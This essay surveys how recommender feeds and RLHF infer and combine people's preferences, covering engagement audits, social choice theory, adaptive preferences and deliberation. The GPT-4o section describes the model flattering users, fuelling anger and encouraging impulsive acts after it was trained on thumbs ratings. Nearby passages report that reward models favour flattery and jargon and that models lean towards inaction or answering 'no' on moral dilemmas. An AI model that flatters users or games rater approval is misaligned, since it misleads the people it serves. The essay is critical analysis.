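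Shops have had some success with the same approach. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven. Donnelly's group measured the gains as consumer surplus, the value of purchases to buyers beyond what they pay. Economists estimate this surplus from people's choices, so the result depends on the assumption that shoppers buy what is good for them.

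### When more time means less benefit

That assumption is harder to defend for a stream of short videos. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

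A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, and the second lasts until the impulsive side lets go. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p).

The reflective side knows roughly what a visit will be like, and keeps the user away altogether if the benefit would be negative.

Suppose a man gets a value of 2 from each video, his time is worth 1 per video, and q is 0.8. He wants to watch five videos on average, for a net gain of 5. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to resist but no better.

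| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | He stays away | 0 |

A company that maximises viewing time will keep making its videos harder to resist until the user gets nothing out of his visits. If it goes any further, he will delete the app, even though he was one of its heaviest users. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating viewing time as a measure of preference.

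The company can't avoid this by tracking viewing time more closely. If it had instead made videos that held his interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.875, he would also have watched eight per visit, but his benefit would have been 8 instead of 2. The viewing figures would be the same for both changes. Whether he comes back is a better signal because his reflective side controls that decision. However, a return visit shows only that he expects to gain something.

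Tempting content isn't necessarily bad in this model. If more tempting videos are also more enjoyable, viewing and benefit can rise together for a while before diverging. The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. Present bias would raise the same question of which preferences to treat as real.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

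In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

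The effects below compare the tweets the algorithm chose with the most recent tweets. They are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
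| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. By the standard of revealed preference, then, users preferred the algorithm. Their stated preferences also favored it, but only slightly, and for political tweets they favored the chronological feed. The audit therefore supports the common complaint that feeds show people things they don't want, but mainly for political content.

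Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This is promising, but it adds a goal that the users hadn't stated. Nobody used either feed, and the algorithm had picked half of the tweets in the pool.

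A later audit suggests that the mismatch comes from the posts the algorithm promotes rather than the accounts people follow. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended not to, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the Republicans' correlation was slightly positive.

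People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. People often reply to object. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm with these weights would treat an angry reply as strong evidence that the user wants more of the same. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, but they haven't tested it experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

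### Changing the feed

Audits compare lists of posts. To find out whether people are better off with a different feed, researchers have to let them use one.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's own X feeds by the values they said they wanted to see, in two experiments with 141 and 250 people. Participants could tell the re-ranked feed from the original without labels, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The new order had almost nothing in common with the old one. This shows that a feed can follow stated values closely enough for users to notice, but not that they would be happier with it after a month.

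In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a large field experiment on Facebook that prompted people to actively choose which news outlets to get, without changing the ranking. The outlets in people's feeds became less partisan and closer to their stated preferences, and the change in slant persisted. Part of the gap between what people want and what they see may therefore exist because they were never asked to choose.

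In the largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered Facebook, Reddit and X feeds to serve goals the researchers had chosen. The study included 9,386 people, and the changes lasted six months around the 2024 American election. Five new rankings promoted posts that might reduce hostility, or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by a similar amount.

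But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. A feed can therefore be better for society by one measure but slightly less pleasant to read. Stray and colleagues' results provide little evidence about ranking by each user's own stated values, and nobody seems to have published a long field trial of it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's answers, like clicks, can be a poor guide to what users want, even though a rating is a deliberate judgement and a click takes little thought.

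OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions in response to the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

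The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

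The tests OpenAI ran before releasing the update didn't include one for sycophancy, and its automated evaluations looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people reward flattery when they rate single answers, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a trial that counts the same ratings. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

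OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused, because the company changed several things at once and published no comparison in which only the ratings differed.

### What reward models learn from annotators

Outside researchers can run controlled comparisons on publicly available reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and of three chatbots acting as judges.

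The reward models preferred the longer answer 60% of the time and the one with a list 90% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and least often on lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

The pattern was different for flattery. People and the reward models each chose the flattering answer about half the time, while the chatbots acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human annotators with such judges could therefore make flattery worse, but keeping the humans would still reward a fair amount of it.

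Some of these tastes can be traced to the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time, and for jargon they had done so 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18, but a chatbot trained to maximise reward still gains by adding jargon wherever doing so lowers its reward by less than that in other ways. The annotators may not have liked the jargon itself, since answers with technical terms may also have been more accurate.

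When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a standard test of reward models. The improvement is modest, and the method requires knowing in advance which features to correct.

Asking people what they value in an answer only partly helps in inferring their preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used the PRISM ratings to compare people's stated priorities with what they rewarded. The priorities matched the qualities people perceived in answers, but on average they had almost no relation to measurable features of the text. Specific requests were more informative, as what people said about length gave some indication of how much it affected their ratings.

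### Moral advice

Chatbots can also have stronger biases than the people they learn from. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Many people show omission bias, judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The models showed this bias more strongly than the human sample and usually endorsed inaction.

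A second study found that most of the models, but not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people didn't share. Such a model may answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, and also when asked whether to keep quiet about the same colleague.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from this fine-tuning. Developers use human feedback at this stage, but they also use written examples and company rules about caution. The comparison can't show whether annotators preferred advice to do nothing or were following instructions.

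Results like these can depend on small details of the test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements, and argued that earlier conclusions from such tests don't hold. This criticism supports the finding of a tendency to say no, since that tendency is an effect of wording, but it casts some doubt on the other finding.

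It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still have these biases. Flattery, vagueness and omission bias were all measured in models released by mid-2025, and developers have had time to respond. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, from January 2026, tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on dilemmas from earlier human studies, but because it used different dilemmas, it doesn't show whether these biases have shrunk. Researchers could cheaply repeat the original tests on current models to find out.

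### Missing measurements

None of these studies observed what users truly preferred. The Google engineers compared recommendations with the routes people took, and Milli and colleagues used survey answers to judge tweets that an algorithm had picked for engagement. When engagement and survey answers conflict, the survey is not necessarily right, because people may construct their answers on the spot or give ones that reflect well on them. The product may also have shaped the answers. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions.

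Companies hold much better data than outside researchers and decide what to release. Google says that privacy rules prevent it from publishing its trip data, and OpenAI described the results of its user trial as favourable without giving the numbers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. If so, some companies have measured the gap between engagement and stated preference far more precisely than any outside audit has.

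Outside researchers mostly rely on volunteers who install a browser extension, which can't record what people do in mobile apps. In Stray and colleagues' study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the last survey received only 3,739 responses. The people who stayed didn't differ measurably from those who left, but both groups had agreed to let researchers rearrange their feeds for six months, and the study couldn't recruit users who had deleted their accounts before it began.

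## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even a company that knew exactly what each of its users wanted would have to decide what to do when they wanted different things. A video site can often avoid the decision by giving each user a different feed. In standard RLHF, though, the developer fits one reward model to the judgements of many annotators, and the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreements as noise around a single true score. If the annotators really want different things, the developer has in effect adopted a rule for whose preferences prevail, often without realising it.

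### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose ten people compare two chatbot answers, A and B. Seven prefer A by a utility gap of 1, and three prefer B by a gap of 4. If a unit of utility means the same for everyone, B's average utility is higher by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. But A wins a majority vote by seven to three.

RLHF gives a result between these two. At β = 1, the seven pick A 73% of the time and the three pick it 2% of the time, so

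P(A chosen) = 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.52.

The reward model therefore scores A about 0.07 higher, and later training pushes the chatbot towards A.

Random error reduces A's share from 70% to 52%. People make more errors when they care less, so the seven pick B over a quarter of the time, while the three rarely pick A. The errors therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel. At β = 0.5 they would be common enough for B to win 53% of comparisons, and at very low values of β the shares closely follow average utility. But at β = 1 the three already pick B 98% of the time, so stronger feelings can raise that figure by at most two percentage points. Even if B mattered a thousand times more to the three, A would still win 51% of comparisons.

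The developer also can't tell which kind of population produced the data. If all ten people preferred A by 0.07, A would again win 52% of comparisons, but A would now be the better answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity arises whenever the chance of choosing an option isn't a linear function of the utility gap. More data won't resolve the ambiguity if each comparison comes from a different, anonymous person.

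Asking each person twice would help tell the two groups apart. In the divided group, a person's two answers would match about 71% of the time, compared with 50% in the uniform group. This works only if the second answer is a fresh judgement and if people's inconsistency reflects weak preferences rather than the unstable answers that repeated questioning often reveals.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

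In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all the conditions he set for a reasonable rule. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings and produce a complete and transitive result. If everyone ranks A above B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C. No one person's preferences may always prevail.

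Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each person's ranking is consistent. A reward model can't produce a cycle, because it gives every answer a number, so it has to violate one of Arrow's other conditions.

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 uses preferences between gambles, which show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that, apart from a constant, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

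W = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ.

This is the main formal argument for adding up preferences, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, they still describe the same preferences, but they count ten times as much in the sum unless we divide her weight by 10. To weight people equally, somebody has to decide how much of Ann's utility equals one unit of Bob's. No choice either of them makes on their own behalf reveals this. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's problem remains even if the rule can use the strength of each person's preferences, as long as it can't compare strengths between people.

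One of Harsanyi's assumptions is also disputed. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that when two people have an equal claim to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. A weighted sum that treats the two people equally gives both procedures the same score.

RLHF gives everyone the same β, so careful choosing can look like a strong preference. If the three people who nearly always pick B had a utility gap of only 1 and a β of 4, they would make exactly the same choices, but average utility would favour A by 0.4.

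Envy and goods valued for status make comparisons harder, because one person's utility then depends on what others have. Economists call goods such as a prestigious job title positional, since part of their value comes from other people not having them. Suppose a machine estimates that giving Ann a new title would raise her utility by 5 and lower Bob's by 4, for a total gain of 1. If Bob's loss is really 6, the total falls by 1 instead. Errors in comparing people matter less when everyone benefits, as can happen with ordinary goods. With envy, a machine that adds up utilities might refuse to help someone. If giving Bob $2 raises his utility by 2 but lowers that of three neighbours by 1 each, the total falls by 1, so the machine wouldn't give him the money.

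### RLHF as a voting rule

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that each option should earn a point for every option a voter ranks below it. For chatbot answers, the Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* that RLHF implicitly combines different annotators' preferences by this rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the main mathematical identity behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

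The proof is short if comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each answer any reward. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts that each answer will win the same share of comparisons as it actually wins. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the answer with the higher Borda score gets the higher reward.

Borda's rule breaks Arrow's independence condition. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are on offer, A wins by 60 to 40. If C is included, A earns 120 points (60 wins over B and 60 over C) and B earns 140 (40 wins over A and 100 over C), so B wins even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

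Annotators who understand this can exploit it, as Hadfield-Menell notes in his talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*. If the 60 people falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 80 and A wins.

The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so how a model tends to phrase its answers can influence a result meant to reflect what people want.

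Shirali and colleagues also show how the rule can favour mediocre answers. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average utility, yet they win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. Halpern and colleagues point out that this tendency can be seen as a virtue, since Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. For summaries, though, two-thirds of users would be happier with the length they prefer.

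Real reward models can depart from Borda's rule. Some developers reduce each set of judgements to a majority verdict, which discards the size of the majority. A model also has to score all answers with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, in a simple class of reward models, this constraint can lead the model to rank one answer above another that every annotator considers better.

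### How much average utility can be lost

Knowing that RLHF sometimes picks the wrong answer doesn't tell a developer how much worse off users will be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a quantity from voting theory:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the method).

A distortion of 2 means the method achieves, in the worst case, half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues put every user's utilities between 0 and 1, so the gaps in the ten-person example become 0.25 and 1, and β becomes 4. If each person's less preferred answer is worth 0, choosing A gives an average utility of 0.175 and choosing B gives 0.3, which is 1.7 times as high.

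If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is 2.07 at β = 4 and about 5 at β = 10. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority loves one answer and the majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so the data give no hint of which answer the minority loves.

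Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound. It looks for a way of responding that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other, and it does this without giving answers scores. It may mix several answers if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gölz and colleagues' results for large β are roughly as follows.

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Required to stay close to the earlier model |
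|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it wouldn't help the minority in the ten-person example. With only two answers available, it also picks A, because A wins 52% of comparisons.

RLHF does so badly in the last column because the answers people compared may differ from those the chatbot can give. Suppose nearly every comparison includes an excellent answer, C, which the chatbot hardly ever produces. Most people like answer A a little and B not at all, but a tiny minority loves B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the few people who love B can give it a slightly better record than A. If the chatbot isn't allowed to change enough to produce C, RLHF trains it to give B rather than A.

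In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the earlier model gives it. If these two frequencies never differ by more than a factor of 20 for any answer, B is about 3. With no mismatch, the distortion grows in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

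This is a good defence of RLHF against the charge of exponential failure, and it suggests a practical remedy, collecting comparisons of answers from the model about to be trained. However, the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes too far in calling the result "nearly as useful on average" as the best possible model, because at β = 10 even the best method may lose a factor of 5. These are worst-case bounds, though, and the loss in a real population may be much smaller. They also assume that everyone has the same β and that nobody's utility range exceeds 1, so they rely on the comparisons between people that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

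### Giving different people different answers

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to users who belong to known, possibly overlapping groups, such as teachers or people over 60. The method achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, and does better where a group's members share a favourite.

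They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, the best single policy for that group would have given 8% more average utility than the new method and 28% more than ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's.

Other methods don't require known groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden profile for each user and adjusts the rewards to fit it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals and looks for policies under which no group could do better without another doing worse. In the ten-person example, both A and B pass that test, so a developer would still have to choose between them.

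Shirali and colleagues studied methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They found that if such a method is guaranteed to find the policy that is best on average across users, it can use only the comparisons on which all types of user agree, even when every type has given feedback on every pair. To use the rest, they conclude, developers need separate reward models for different users, which take more computation to train and more space to store.

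Personalisation also has limits that better algorithms won't remove. It may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. And when the answer given to one user affects other people, as with a request for help making a weapon, the developer needs a rule that applies to everyone.

### Which compromises people prefer

If one rule has to serve everybody, developers could ask people how to balance competing interests. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the proposal that was the "best compromise" between three equally large groups. In one case, the proposals changed how much each group would save on a medical visit.

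| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A third proposal was worse on both measures. The utilitarian rule, as the researchers applied it, chooses the largest sum. A rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining chooses the largest product, which penalises leaving any group with almost nothing.

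When the product and sum rules favoured different proposals, people who saw charts of the proposals chose the one with the larger product 67% to 76% of the time and the one with the larger sum 11% to 18% of the time. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. The charts evidently helped people understand the proposals, because without them only 42% chose the proposal that both rules ranked best, compared with 33% expected from guessing. People also preferred the product rule to one that helps only the worst-off group.

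The experiment is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group out. It is weaker evidence against utilitarianism, because the researchers added up dollars, days and years of life, not utility. As they note, the proposal with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. A utilitarian who thinks the first $51 is worth much more to a group than the next $50 would also choose the equal proposal. The wording may also have influenced people's choices, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something.

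The product rule has the advantage of not needing a common unit, because multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and changes no decision. But it does need a starting point for each person, which the developer has to justify. If each group had already saved $100 and the rule counted total savings, the unequal proposal would have the larger product. Shirali and colleagues use this dependence on the starting point to argue for averaging. Adding a constant to someone's utilities changes none of her choices, and they prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums always give the same ranking whichever constant the developer uses. A developer who uses a sum still has to justify a common unit.

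### Fair terms between people with different moral views

Many political theorists think adding up preferences is the wrong way to settle moral disagreements. For example, some people believe a chatbot should explain the law on assisted dying to anyone who asks, and others believe it should refuse. Both sides are making claims about what is right, but adding them up treats them as wants, which gives the side with more intense feelings an advantage unrelated to its reasons.

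Adding up preferences can also mean sacrificing a few people to many. If a neighbour's religious practice bothers a thousand people by 1 unit each, and giving it up would make her 500 units worse off, the total is higher if she is stopped. Leaving intolerant or malicious preferences out of the sum would protect her, but deciding which ones to leave out takes a moral judgement that can't be derived from the sum itself.

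John Rawls argued that free people who reason well will keep disagreeing about morality, so a fair society needs terms that each of them can accept. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in 2020. He argues that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles for AI, because building in one moral theory, even a true one, would impose it on people who reject it. He discusses three ways to find such principles.

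One approach is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share for their own reasons. Human rights are his leading candidate, because religious and secular traditions around the world support them. He acknowledges that they were designed mainly to govern how states treat people, and that the most widely accepted ones prohibit actions but give little guidance on which goals to pursue. Published codes of AI ethics agree less than they seem to. A 2019 review of 84 documents found that they used the same words, such as "fairness", but differed over what those words required, and that few came from Africa or Latin America.

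Another approach, Rawls's veil of ignorance, is to work out what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and probably to remain under human control. More tentatively, he suggests they might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

Utilitarians can reply that the veil supports adding up preferences. Harsanyi argued in 1953 that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. In the ten-person example, she would have a 70% chance of preferring A by 1 and a 30% chance of preferring B by 4, so she would choose B. Rawls answered that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning such probabilities and wouldn't gamble with their basic freedoms. His answer is persuasive for freedom of religion but much less so for the length of a summary, where nobody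 has much to lose.

Utilitarians can also defend the religious neighbour's right to worship. A society that let irritated majorities stop people worshipping would make everyone less secure, so a firm right may produce more utility in the long run than calculating utility case by case. The weakness of this defence is that the right then depends on a forecast of its effects. But utilitarians are correct that shared principles leave many conflicts unresolved. For example, most codes include both privacy and safety, and a chatbot that learns of a threat may have to trade one against the other.

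Gabriel's remaining option is social choice, either by continually adding up people's views or by letting them vote on principles. He sees more promise in voting, because people who have endorsed a principle have more reason to accept its results. Someone would still have to decide who votes and by what rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. The outcome would also depend on when people voted, since they may want something different after discussing the question with those who disagree.

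## Preferences that adapt to circumstances or change in discussion

Votes and reward models both record what people want when asked. Political theorists have long objected that institutions partly shape those wants. Laws, schools and employers determine which options people have, and people adjust what they want to fit those options.

Owning something can change how much a person values it. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a mug and asked how much money they would take for it. Other students had no mug and could choose to receive either a mug or money. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, yet the typical owner valued the mug at about $7 and the typical chooser at about $3. A government therefore can't simply assign each thing to whoever values it most, because people may value it more once the law has made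 it theirs. A company that wanted to know how much its users value privacy would have the same difficulty, since the answer might depend on whether their accounts had been private from the start.

### Learning to want less

Elster's main example in *Sour grapes* (1983) is a fable in which a hungry fox can't reach ripe grapes on a high trellis and decides they are too green to eat. By his own preferences, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he won't get any, so his opinion is a poor reason for giving them to somebody else. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

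The fox in the fable of the sour grapes doesn't notice his preference changing, whereas a Buddhist trains himself to want less. Elster adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy preferences would not help anyone choose between policies.

If a machine only watched the fox and knew the grapes were out of reach, it would not at first conclude that he didn't want them. It would wrongly conclude this if it asked him, or if he had grown so used to going without grapes that he walked past some he could reach.

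LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster's definition covers only how a preference forms, not how well the person's life is going. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who live badly and don't complain. Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in a district near Calcutta. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were especially deprived. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. If an AI system divided medical care or pay rises according to how strongly people asked for them, it would give the least to people like these.

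The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that a democracy shouldn't always defer to existing preferences. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* summarises his argument, which covers three kinds of case. People may want something as citizens that they don't choose as consumers, as when someone who watches trashy television votes to fund serious programmes. Their preferences may have adapted to limited opportunities or unjust conditions. Or they may make a series of choices that damages their lives as a whole, such as repeatedly deciding to smoke one more cigarette.

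### The danger of overruling people

People can dismiss any preference they dislike by calling it adaptive. Suppose a woman applies only for part-time jobs. Employers may have taught her not to hope for anything better, or she may want the time for something else. An official who always assumes she has lowered her hopes will sometimes overrule a good preference, and a job site that makes the same assumption will do so for millions of people.

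Adaptation is not always a defect. A man who gives up his hope of becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching has adapted to his circumstances, and few people would want him to be miserable again. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that hardly any critics want to disregard adaptive preferences altogether. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that many women who seem to have accepted unfair terms are making the best bargain they can, and that the problem is their options rather than their preferences.

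The best response to adapted preferences is to add options and let people choose. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee everyone real opportunities, such as schooling and enough to eat, while leaving people free to turn them down, as someone with enough food does by fasting. Elster's test for whether a preference is merely adaptive fits this approach. Suppose a man prefers the city while he lives there and the country after he moves. If he moves back and prefers the city again, he was only adapting to wherever he lived. If he still prefers the country, his preference changed because he learned something.

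A job site could easily apply the same idea by showing the woman some senior full-time posts at firms that do promote women, alongside the part-time ones, and seeing where she applies. If she passed over the senior posts once, that would prove little, because a person who has long expected nothing may not believe the offer. Someone also has to decide which options are worth adding. And people who see more possibilities sometimes become less content, so a machine that maximised reported satisfaction could score higher by hiding the senior posts.

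Sunstein's defenders can add that leaving preferences alone isn't neutral, since existing laws and defaults helped to form them. This is true, and it means that officials and machines need a reason for the influence they already have, but it doesn't entitle them to form preferences differently.

### A weekend of discussion

Discussion can also change preferences without anyone overruling them. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) notes that political philosophers have stressed discussion, while formal theorists have mostly studied how to combine existing preferences.

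*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 American registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants came from a nationally representative panel. They read briefing papers that experts from opposing sides had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Before and after the event, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered nearly the same questions but didn't take part.

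The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards, and Republicans' average rating of the proposal fell from 7.05 to 4.72. Republican support for letting people who had arrived illegally as children stay rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved too, by as much as 40 percentage points on the most ambitious proposals for redistribution. The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, while the control group's views hardly changed.

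Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later. The participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and most of the remaining change disappeared when they were compared with the control group.

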